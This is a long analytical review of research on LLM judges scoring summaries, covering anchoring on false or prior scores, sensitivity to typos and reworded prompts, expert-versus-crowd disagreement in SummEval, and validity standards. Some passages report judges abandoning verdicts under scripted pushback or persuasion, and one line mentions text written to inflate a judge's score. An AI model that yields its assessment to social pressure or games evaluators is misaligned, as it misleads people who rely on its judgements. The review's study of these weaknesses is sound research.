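On coherence and relevance, Gemini's scores went from modest agreement with the experts' scores to systematic disagreement. Variation between runs can't explain this change. Gemini was set to pick the most likely word at every step, so repeating the same prompt should have given nearly the same scores.

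Chaudhary and colleagues write that they calculated alpha from three experts and Gemini together, but four raters can't produce a value as low as the −0.86 reported for fluency. The worst case is something like three experts who give every summary a 5 and a judge that gives every summary a 1. Three of the six pairs of raters then differ by four points, so the observed disagreement is 8. The expected disagreement is 6, and alpha is 1 − 8/6, or −0.33. With two raters, alpha can fall to −1, so the table probably compares Gemini with a single combined expert rating. If so, −0.86 is close to what a judge would get by copying the false 1 almost every time.

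The false rating moved Gemini a long way, but it is much less clear that it would have moved a person less, because no human rater saw it. The SummEval experts revised some of their scores after seeing their colleagues'. Gemini's deference was also not obviously wrong. The prompt presented the rating as genuine and didn't tell Gemini to ignore it, and a rater who thinks the expert knows better has a reason to move towards the expert's score. But Gemini had the article, the summary and the definition, so it could have checked the rating. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't try a prompt with the experts' real rating, or one with the false number and no source. Either would have helped to separate deference to experts from a pull towards any number in the prompt.

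Two of the four criteria, fluency and consistency, are also poor examples of a working measurement breaking down. Gemini's agreement with the experts on them was already negative before the false rating, perhaps because Gemini scored more harshly. The share of unchanged scores is also hard to interpret, since it counts a one-point change the same as a four-point change. A summary that Gemini had already given a 1 couldn't score lower, which may partly explain why 31% of the consistency scores stayed the same.

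Chaudhary and colleagues also found that Gemini's scores under the four prompting styles agreed with one another, with alphas from 0.63 to 0.78, and agreed more closely than the experts' scores did on every criterion except consistency. They take this as a sign of robustness to the prompt. But, as with Haldar and Hockenmaier's repeated runs, this compares one model's agreement with itself to agreement among different people.

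### A prior score in the metadata

Newer models' scores also move, though by much less. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Five of the texts were summaries, which the judges scored with a rubric adapted from SummEval. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also included a statement that the text was a revision. In the third, it included an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The researchers ran each combination of judge, text, condition and sampling temperature 100 times, so run-to-run noise largely averages out.

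With the full metadata, scores for the summaries fell by an average of 0.32 points. Over all 20 texts, the drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. If 4 is the pass mark, the metadata lowered Claude's pass rate by 22 percentage points.

These shifts are much smaller than Gemini's, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because a line of metadata carries less authority than a human expert's opinion, and a random score below 4 is usually less extreme than a 1.

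Metadata containing a prior score may shift an LLM judge's score regardless of what the prior score was. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 put a probability of 0.93 on a 5 when it saw no metadata. With the metadata, it put almost all the probability on a 4, and the result was practically the same for prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have treated the repeat attempt as a sign that the text had already failed. On a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score.

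A judge influenced by a prior score can't give the user an independent second opinion. The influence is reasonable if the user wants the judge's best guess given everything in the prompt, because Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't tell the judges that the prior scores were random, and a genuine low score would be some evidence of a weak text. Real systems that send rejected texts back for revision attach low prior scores to exactly those texts, so the shift doesn't cancel out when someone compares them with new ones.

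People are also swayed by numbers they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that 25% of African countries were in the UN, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. A human rater who saw an earlier score would probably drift towards it too. Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment shows that earlier scores influence these LLM judges, but it tested no people, so it leaves open whether human raters would be influenced less.

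### Familiar text, round numbers and earlier answers

A judge's scores can also depend on the wrong features of a text, even when the prompt contains nothing false. Stureborg and colleagues examined this on SummEval with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starting with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. They grouped the summaries by score and averaged each group's perplexity.

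Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it gave a 5 averaged 5.34. For summaries that experts gave the same scores, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. Stureborg and colleagues call GPT-4's larger drop a familiarity bias, meaning a preference for text that resembles what the model would write.

This result suggests a bias, but it doesn't come from a perturbation test. Clumsy summaries are often surprising as well, which is presumably why the experts also tended to give lower scores to summaries with higher perplexity. Isolating the bias would require making a summary less predictable without making it worse. The figures for the source articles are harder to explain by summary quality. Articles whose summaries got a 5 for coherence from GPT-4 had lower average perplexity than articles whose summaries got a 2 (6.51 against 8.32). The experts' ratings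 showed no such relationship (7.63 against 7.67). Easier articles might still lead to better summaries, but then the experts' ratings should have reflected that too.

Stureborg and colleagues also asked for scores from 1 to 100 and collected 64,000. Most fell between 70 and 100, and 90 and 95 were far more common than nearby scores such as 92. People favour round numbers too. A 100-point scale therefore doesn't give 100 levels of measurement, and a perturbation that should lower a score by three points may leave it unchanged or lower it by five.

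The third bias appears when one prompt asks for scores on all four criteria. GPT-4 scored coherence first and consistency next, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 in the human ratings. A summary can be well organised and false, but with a correlation that high, the consistency score adds almost nothing to the coherence score. The researchers suggest that the model uses the score it has just written as an anchor for the next one. They also moved coherence to different places in the order, using GPT-3.5. The correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.40 when coherence came first and 0.36 when it came third. Since only the order changed, this is cleaner evidence that earlier answers influence later ones, but the effect is modest.

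If a test inserts an error by changing David Meadwell to David Marshall in the Queen's Guard summary, and a judge lowers all four scores, the judge may have detected one factual error and carried the low score over to the other criteria.

### Layout and typing errors

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, the toolkit by Dev and colleagues, tests formatting changes directly. They applied it to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick and concluded that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. None of their benchmarks contains summaries. The closest is a set of student essays that the judges graded from 1 to 6.

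The harness measures how often a judge's score matches a target label, not whether the score changed. A judge that gives the same wrong score to the original and the reformatted version therefore fails the test, even though its score is stable. The harness also submits unaltered copies as a baseline. The table gives average accuracy across the four judges, with the three layout tests combined.

| Texts | Unaltered copies | Layout changes | Paraphrases |
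|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (Persuade) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 68.2% | 55.6% | 71.7% |
| Security misuse (FORTRESS) | 83.3% | 78.3% | 57.5% |

The judges were slightly more accurate on reformatted essays than on untouched copies, so layout can't explain their low accuracy on essays. On HarmBench, accuracy was lower when the layout was changed. On FORTRESS, paraphrases reduced accuracy much more than layout changes did. Each test had about ten samples, so one essay moves a judge's accuracy by about ten points. The four judges were often wrong about essays, but these results don't establish that blank lines and indentation caused the errors.

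Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, have a far larger sample and compare each judge with its own verdict on the clean text. They took 3,822 short responses to questions designed to elicit stereotypes and asked four judges whether each response favoured one person, favoured the other or stayed neutral. Then they added spelling mistakes, informal spellings or missing punctuation and asked again. At the level they consider closest to real user text, the share of verdicts that changed was:

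| Judge | Missing punctuation | Typing errors | All three kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The weaker judges' mistakes tended to go in one direction. With typing errors in the text, Llama's verdict changed from neutral to favouring someone 240 times, and from favouring someone to neutral only twice. Averaging over many texts would not remove this bias. GPT-5.4's verdicts changed about equally in the two directions, 30 times and 24 times.

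A judge that changes 2% of its verdicts on text full of typos seems fairly robust, and a person might do no better, but Ryu and colleagues ran no human study. Some of their edits also garble the names that the judge has to match. The results don't apply directly to SummEval, where a spelling mistake should lower the fluency score.

Accidental noise isn't the only risk, since people can also write text deliberately to raise an LLM judge's score without improving the quality.

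### Reworded instructions

The strongest recent evidence from SummEval concerns changes to the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, selected 250 summaries and asked 25 judges to rate their coherence from 1 to 5. Each judge rated a summary twice with the same prompt and also with a prompt that asked for the same thing in different words. The difference between the two rates of agreement is the cost of rewording, separated from the judge's own noise. Here are six of the judges:

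| Judge | Same score, same prompt | Same score, reworded prompt | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 83% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 77% | 22 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Rewording lowered DeepSeek's agreement the least, but only because that agreement was already low. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from judges whose answers repeat less than 90% of the time. Among the remaining judges, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points on coherence and by 3 to 6 points on three tasks where the judge chose between two answers.

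On coherence, a harmless change to the instructions changed most of these judges' scores more often than a rerun did, contrary to what supporters of replacement would expect. However, the measure counts a move from 4 to 3 the same as a move from 5 to 1, so the results show how often scores changed but little about how far. No one independent checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, either. If one wording sets a slightly higher bar for a "coherent" summary, a careful human rater might respond to it as well.

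Subtracting the baseline can also show that most of a judge's verdict changes would have happened without the perturbation. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) finds that GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts when the rubric was reworded and 6.8% when nothing was reworded. The remaining effect of 1.1 points wasn't statistically significant. The other three judges showed significant effects of 3.5 to 7.6 points.

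In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are steadier than LLM judges. Ten freelance annotators rated 650 items using the same reworded instructions as the models. Their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure. Five LLM judges scored 0.89 when the same prompt was run five times, but averaged about 0.40 across five wordings.

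This is rare direct evidence that people handle a quality-preserving perturbation better than LLM judges do, even though the comparison disadvantages people by counting disagreement between individuals as well as between wordings. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because Subasic and colleagues report normalising the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If they rescaled kappa from its full range of −1 to 1 and left the judges' figures unchanged, the human value on the judges' scale would be 0.60.

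They also found that the wording could change which of four models came out best on SummEval, as it did in two of four comparisons between wordings. But on three other datasets, the correlation with human ratings was at most 0.02 higher for the best wording than for the default. Individual scores can therefore move a good deal while the correlation hardly changes, as critics suspect of judges validated by correlation alone.

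### Arguing with the judge

The largest recent numbers come from *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta paper that tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond to pushback. The 14 tasks included classifying unsafe or toxic text and spotting AI writing, but none involved summaries. After a judge gave its verdict, the researchers challenged it for up to ten turns with mild doubt, a counterargument, a claim of expert authority or an invented consensus of three reviewers. In the hardest condition, another model wrote new arguments in response to the judge's answers.

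According to the abstract, every model changes its verdict 25–71% of the time under scripted pushback and 62–91% of the time against the persuading model. Those ranges match the lowest and highest averages for individual tasks, so they don't seem to describe individual models. The 25–71% range comes from the invented consensus on yes-or-no tasks. The 62–91% range also counts a verdict as changed if any one of three persuaders succeeded. A single persuader succeeded considerably less often in some pairings. Grok 4.1 Reasoning, for instance, changed the verdicts of models from other companies 36% of the time.

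The researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted pushback changed 12 to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29% on the borderline sample. The persuaders changed about 70% of verdicts in both samples.

Under scripted pushback, 56 to 63% of verdict changes were away from the correct answer, rising to 70% with a persuader. *Jagged Judges* takes this as evidence that pressure corrupts verdicts. But if a judge is initially right 60% of the time and flips yes-or-no verdicts at random, 60% of its flips will also be away from the correct answer. The safer conclusion is that pushback didn't prompt useful reconsideration.

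How much this matters depends on how people use the judge. When a judge scores a summary once and nobody challenges the score, the relevant tests are repeated runs, a random string in the prompt and a change in the order of arguments, which altered only 2 to 9% of verdicts. Part of that is ordinary noise, since the random string changed 4.1% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and running the same prompt again changed 3.7%.

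Meta's researchers state that they have no human baseline, but they report that judges changed their verdicts more often on items that had divided human annotators. On one yes-or-no task, the rates under the invented consensus were 37% for those items and 27% for the rest. Some of the instability therefore comes from the questions themselves, and people might waver on the same items.

### What makes scores steadier

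Defenders of LLM judges reply that many of these results come from poor practice, such as taking a single score from a single prompt. Averaging several scores helps in some settings. Stureborg and colleagues found that averaging ten samples from GPT-4 raised its mean Kendall's tau with the SummEval experts from 0.34 to 0.40 on a scale of 1 to 5. On a scale of 1 to 10, however, averaging lowered it from 0.43 to 0.39, so a single score on the wider scale agreed with the experts better than an average on the narrower one. The single scores came from the model's most deterministic setting and the samples from a much more random one, so averaging had to offset the extra noise in each sample.

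Subasic and colleagues instead averaged the scores from five wordings. On their three datasets with human ratings, this raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.42 to 0.54, from 0.47 to 0.55, and from 0.49 to 0.54. Taking the most common of the five scores brought little or no gain. Their best results, up to 0.63, came from keeping a score only when more than half of the wordings agreed on it. But outside yes-or-no tasks, 41% of cases had no such majority, so that method looks better partly because it drops the hard cases. They acknowledge that asking five times with the same wording might have achieved some of the gain.

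Better prompts help only sometimes. Asking about one criterion at a time removes earlier scores that can act as anchors, and Stureborg and colleagues made this part of a method that beat their own reimplementation of G-Eval on a separate collection of news summaries. Telling the judge to ignore irrelevant information is less dependable. On one summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the metadata lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with an explicit warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, the score no longer varied with the size of the prior score, but it still dropped overall.

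The same warning worked when GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages. A false earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the false label was present. The surest remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt, which is easy for anyone who controls the prompt and knows the score is there.

Normalising the text before it reaches the judge should work similarly for layout, since a program can delete stray spaces and blank lines. Ryu and colleagues didn't test whether correcting the spelling restores the original verdicts. On SummEval, a spelling corrector would also remove errors that the fluency score is supposed to penalise, and might change an unusual surname into a wrong one.

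Newer models resist some perturbations better. Gemma 4, from 2026, changed about a ninth as many verdicts under typing errors as Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. But in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, prior scores moved the same Llama model least and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, most. A judge that resists one perturbation may therefore be moved by another, so users need to test it on the kinds that occur in their own prompts and texts.

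## The case that agreement with human ratings is the wrong test

Supporters and critics of LLM judges mostly assume that a good judge gives the scores people would give. Other researchers question this assumption. They first ask which people gave the ratings, what instructions those people followed, and whether the ratings measure the quality of a summary at all. For example, SummEval has two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries, and the two sets barely agree.

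### Two panels on the same summaries

Fabbri and colleagues print three machine summaries of the Queen's Guard story with the average scores from the three experts and the five crowdworkers. One summary is clear and accurate. In another, the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" and it is unclear who lost his footing. The last repeats itself, as in "caught on camera camera camera".

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
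|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Accurate | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| "Manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| "Manhole cover" | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| "Camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| "Camera camera camera" | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts took off the most points on the criterion where the fault lies. The crowdworkers' average scores were all between 2.8 and 4.0, and the crowd rated the manhole-cover summary slightly more relevant than the accurate one. Fabbri and colleagues write that the crowd mistook the repetition for a factual problem. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, since the crowd scored the repetitive summary lowest on fluency.

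They chose these examples to illustrate the difference, but it holds across the whole dataset. When they averaged each panel's scores for every summary, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0, even though both panels had worked from the same instructions. The usual check, which measures how well raters agree with one another, would not have exposed the problem with the crowd's scores. Agreement was 0.49 among the crowd, compared with 0.41 among the experts before they saw each other's scores.

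### One judge, two correlations

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Diya Narayanan works out what this gap does to the validation of an LLM judge. Six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, scored all 1,600 summaries on the four criteria, with the same probability-weighted scoring as G-Eval. Narayanan used a single model family so that size would be the main difference between the judges, and correlated each judge's scores with the average ratings of each panel. These are the results for the largest model, with two comparisons among the humans:

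| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge's scores have an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowd's, so the result of validating the judge depends on which raters are used. The experts' ratings predict the crowd's no better than the judge's scores do, so the low figure isn't evidence of a fault in the judge. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The 3-billion model correlated less with the experts than the 1.5-billion one did, which Narayanan attributes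 to sensitivity to the prompt. Since every model had the same single prompt template, small differences between sizes mean little.

Narayanan also tests some simple explanations. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers let their overall impression of a summary influence all four scores. If so, the crowd's overall impression should at least resemble the experts', but the correlation between the two panels' overall scores is 0.07. The crowd wasn't rewarding length either, since the correlation between its ratings and summary length is at most 0.09. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the crowd's ratings also diverge from those of their three judges, one of which was a Llama model, so the result isn't peculiar to Qwen2.5.

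### Why reliable ratings can still be the wrong ones

Researchers who worry about bad ratings usually check their reliability. Narayanan did this by correlating the scores of single raters within a panel. The result, R₁, is the reliability of one rater. Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

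R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

For coherence, R₁ is 0.56 for an expert and 0.49 for a crowdworker. The average of three experts therefore has a reliability of 0.79 and the average of five crowdworkers has a reliability of 0.83, so the crowd panel is slightly better by this measure.

Some researchers also correct a correlation for noise in the ratings by dividing it by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the highest correlation even a perfect judge could reach. On coherence, this raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033. This method assumes that both panels are sound, and the judge still looks useless when compared with the crowd.

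High reliability doesn't show that ratings measure summary quality, because reliability only measures whether raters agree with each other. If five people misread the task and rated how gripping the news story was, they might agree closely, and their average would be reliable but contain no information about the summaries. LLM judges can likewise agree because they prefer the same surface features, according to *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026). In that case, their agreement is no more trustworthy than agreement among crowdworkers.

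### Differences between systems and between articles

Since the reliability check fails, Narayanan proposes looking at where the variation in the ratings comes from. The statistic is eta squared (η²), the share of variation that comes from differences between group averages. To calculate it, take the squared distance of each score from the overall average and add these up. Then replace every score with the average of its group, repeat the sum, and divide the new total by the old one. Suppose a rater scores two systems' summaries of two articles:

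| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Article 2 | 4 | 2 |

The overall average is 3.5, and the four scores' squared distances from it add up to 5. System A averages 4.5 and system B 2.5. Replacing each score with its system's average gives a total of 4, so η² for system is 4/5, or 0.8. The articles average 4 and 3, and the same calculation gives a total of 1 and an η² of 0.2.

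Suppose another rater gives both summaries of article 1 a 4 and both summaries of article 2 a 3. Article then accounts for all the variance in the scores (η² = 1) and system for none (η² = 0). A whole panel could agree on these scores, but the scores wouldn't help a developer choose between the two systems.

Group averages also differ by chance, so even meaningless ratings have an η² slightly above 0. Narayanan estimated this effect by shuffling the group labels 2,000 times. The ranges below cover the four criteria.

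| Ratings | η² by system | η² by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Largest Qwen2.5 judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's ratings differ between articles by more than chance, but they don't differ between systems. SummEval's main purpose is to compare systems, so the ratings are no use for that, however reliable they are. They might be useful for another purpose, such as finding out which articles lead to summaries that ordinary readers like.

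Narayanan overstates the role of the article in saying that the crowd's ratings vary "mainly by source article". For coherence, about 83% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings reflects agreement among them, but differences between articles account for only 13% of the variation, and about half of that would arise by chance. Most of the agreement must therefore be about individual summaries, though it is unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing on.

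A clerical error could produce much the same pattern. If the crowd's scores had been matched to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the five scores in each set would still agree and the differences between articles would remain, but the differences between systems would disappear. Narayanan checked the copy of the data by reproducing published values of Krippendorff's alpha, but this check could not detect such a mix-up because alpha would stay the same. There is no direct evidence of an error, and the crowd's low fluency score for "camera camera camera" is slight evidence against one. But someone should rule it out before drawing conclusions about crowdworkers.

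Narayanan doesn't identify the cause and warns against taking the result as proof that crowdworkers do poor work. These workers had passed a screening and earned an average of $12 an hour. Only the experts had a second round, so the panels differ in procedure as well as expertise. It is also hard to tell how common the problem is. Of the 13 collections of ratings Narayanan examined, only SummEval allows this check for individual texts, mainly because few others have two identifiable groups rating the same items. There is a partial precedent in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers have ranked systems quite differently.

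### What the raters and the judges were told

Even with the right people, ratings depend on what the raters think they are rating. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that most evidence for LLM judges shows convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an established one. This evidence is only as good as the established measure, here human ratings. The paper cites reviews of human evaluation that found vague instructions and missing definitions over two decades of research.

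They list other kinds of evidence that researchers rarely collect. Discriminant validity requires that scores for different qualities differ when the qualities do. GPT-4 failed this test when it gave nearly identical scores for coherence and consistency in one prompt, as described above. Predictive validity requires that scores predict something observable. For example, a summary's relevance score might predict how well people can answer questions about the article after reading only the summary.

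The three fluency prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues compare, described above, show how easily a judge can be given a different task from the human raters. One paper's judge had to consider spelling, punctuation and word choice as well as grammar. Another's had to decide which of two summaries was more fluent "relative to the passage", although a summary's fluency doesn't depend on the article. Both papers used the same expert ratings as their standard. Low agreement with those ratings could then mean that the judge did a different task well, and high agreement could mean that the difference between the tasks didn't matter. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases from a judge doing the raters' task badly or well. Chehbouni and colleagues also object to the word "disfluency" in the third prompt because it can refer to a speech disorder, but this seems harmless, since the rest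 of the prompt makes the meaning clear.

Following instructions closely can even lower a judge's agreement with human raters. SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, so all of them are faulty under a literal reading of its definition of fluency. The experts evidently ignored the missing capitals, since they gave nearly all the summaries a 4 or 5. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* suggests that this may be one reason its two judges had negative agreement with the experts on fluency, because formatting problems counted as faults under the paper's own rubric. If so, the judges could have raised their agreement only by following their rubric less strictly. The crowdworkers also had negative agreement with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39, nearly the same as Gemma-3's.

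Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a judge's correlation with human ratings doesn't establish its validity unless someone has also examined the ratings and the instructions. They ran no new experiments, and their argument doesn't show that any particular judge is invalid.

### Forty-five questions for users of a judge

*LLJ Cards*, by an overlapping group of researchers, turns this critique into a reporting standard. The standard has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the testing of early versions of the judge, the final set-up, and the validation of the scores.

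Several of the questions address the problems with SummEval. Users should state whether they are reusing data collected for another purpose, where their definitions of the criteria come from, and whether anyone has validated those definitions for the current task. They should report results for separate groups of cases as well as the overall average. Earlier validation doesn't automatically carry over, so a good result on news summaries wouldn't justify using the same judge on medical summaries that inform treatment.

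The card on early testing recommends a pilot study, a practice taken from social science. Before the full run, users try the judge on a small set of random and difficult cases, and they disclose the models and prompts they tried and rejected. The researchers also recommend deciding what the judge must *not* do and testing for it, as a perturbation test does, because people often find unacceptable behaviour easier to describe than ideal behaviour.

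None of the 45 questions is directly about who supplied the ratings used to validate the judge. A thorough answer to the questions about data and validation would include this, but a user could fill in all five cards and report a correlation with "human judgement" without saying whether the humans were experts or crowdworkers. Given Narayanan's result, the cards should have a separate question about who the raters were.

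### Old systems and close contests

Ratings can be valid for the texts that people rated and still provide little information about other texts. SummEval uses summaries from 2017 to 2019 systems, which differ widely in quality. In Fabbri and colleagues' results, the systems' average coherence scores range from 2.3 to 4.2. On consistency, two systems average 3.3 and 3.4, and all but one of the others average above 4.6. Much of a judge's correlation with the consistency ratings may therefore come from recognising those two systems' output.

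Researchers rarely need to distinguish systems that far apart. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers on CNN/DailyMail and found that the average reported improvement was half a point on ROUGE's 100-point scale. When they recalculated the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings on SummEval and a similar collection, using only pairs of systems about that close, it was near zero.

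Deutsch and colleagues also show that 16 systems and 100 articles can establish little about a metric. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between one version of ROUGE and the experts' relevance ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The ranking of the systems by human ratings varied with the articles sampled, too. Rankings from two random samples of 100 articles typically had a Kendall's tau of no more than 0.80 to 0.85 with each other.

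Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, applied the same method to LLM judges. They used answers from general chat models and took the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. One widely used judge, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, ranks models by how often it prefers their answers to those of a reference model. Its Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.87 over all pairs of models, but only 0.20 over pairs less than two points apart, a typical improvement in recent papers. For another judge, Arena-Hard, tau fell from 0.77 to 0.21.

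Some of this fall is unavoidable, because people also find it hard to rank two nearly equal models, and errors in the human ranking matter most for those pairs. A second group of voters would have to judge the same pairs to separate the judge's weakness from the difficulty of the task. But the cause makes little difference to a developer with two similar models, because a correlation of 0.87 gives almost no information about whether the judge can pick the better one. Using several reference models may help. WildBench, which averages over three, still had a tau of 0.46 on close pairs, while none of its reference models gave a tau above 0 on its own.

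### Summaries by current models

For *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, using SummEval's four criteria. Each document had four summaries from LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and five from people. The averages were high and close together:

| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
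| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 3B | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

The worst of these LLMs scores higher on coherence than the best system in SummEval. The raters and documents differ, so the scales may not match exactly, but validating a judge on SummEval does little to test it on differences this small. Summary metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore had weak or no correlation with the students' ratings. *References Matter* shows that these older metrics are less reliable on LLM summaries, but it tested no LLM judges, so it doesn't show whether they do better.

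*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* provides the best evidence on that question. Five models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, video talks and European laws in 24 languages. For each source, people and LLM judges ranked the five machine summaries and one human summary without knowing who wrote them. No model's rankings counted towards the score of its own summaries. People ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons, and LLM judges did so in 70 to 95%.

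The judges agreed with people at a tau of 0.61 to 0.78, so they must have agreed about which machine summaries were better, as well as spotting the human one. Six summaries make 15 pairs, and the human summary is in five of them. A judge that always got those five right and guessed the other ten would agree with people on ten of the 15 pairs on average, which is a tau of 0.33.

But these raters came from the 167 of 787 applicants who passed a test requiring a correlation of at least 0.65 with an expert on every criterion, across 20 sources. The researchers later removed anyone whose ratings correlated less than 0.60 with the other raters', and sent reminders when alpha fell below 0.70, so it is unsurprising that the final alphas are all 0.70 or higher. Each of the five datasets had a single expert, so the LLM judges in effect agreed with people chosen because they agreed with one person.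 That may well be a good way to choose raters, but it also shows that crowdworkers and experts needn't diverge as they do in SummEval, and that a researcher can decide how closely they match.

The two recent studies reach different conclusions about whether people write better summaries than LLMs. On the 48 documents, the students gave the human summaries middling average scores, and Claude 3.5 scored higher on coherence and fluency. In the larger study, newer models did clearly worse than people, mainly on informativeness and faithfulness. The documents, human writers and raters all differ, so either result could be right for its own material. A researcher checking whether a judge works on a new kind of summary can't assume that either result applies.

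### Public ratings and training data

If newer models saw SummEval's public ratings during training, a judge could match the experts partly from memory. In 2025, Chehbouni and colleagues cited evidence that several leading models had memorised popular benchmarks, but wrote that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much this inflates the results of LLM judges.

Narayanan's results provide a little indirect evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had not memorised the whole of SummEval's public release. The release contains both panels' ratings, so a model that had memorised it should also be able to predict the crowd's scores, and none of the Qwen2.5 models could. But a model could still have learned which systems the experts disliked from papers, which discuss the expert ratings much more often than the crowd's.

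Models may also have seen the human summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested whether this affected its comparison by having 81 crowdworkers write 120 new summaries without AI tools. On informativeness and faithfulness, the new summaries' lead over the models was 0.03 to 0.09 points larger, on a five-point scale, than that of the original human summaries of the same sources. The paper concludes that contamination had hidden part of the human advantage. With only 24 new summaries per dataset, though, the new writers may simply have done a slightly better job. The experiment also doesn't test whether models remember ratings, because it only concerns what they write.

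Judges are less able to pass a perturbation test by recalling published ratings. Nobody has published a rating for the version of the Queen's Guard summary in which David Meadwell becomes David Marshall, and a judge that repeated the original's perfect scores from memory would fail the test.

### The reply in favour of expert ratings

Defenders of the usual approach can accept most of these points and still regard the experts' ratings as the best evidence available. Narayanan's own figures support them, since the expert ratings distinguish between systems on all four criteria. On consistency, the expert ratings vary between articles no more than expected by chance, as one would hope for a criterion that compares each summary with its own source. On this view, the problem is mostly confined to the crowdworkers' ratings, which few researchers use.

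The LLM judges also agree more closely with the experts as they get larger, which would be surprising if the expert ratings were arbitrary. On relevance, the largest Qwen2.5 judge has a correlation of 0.59 with the expert panel, the same as one expert has with the other two. The comparison is rough, since an average of three experts is easier to predict than an average of two, and the experts had seen each other's scores. On consistency, the judge's correlation is much lower than the expert's, at 0.61 against 0.93.

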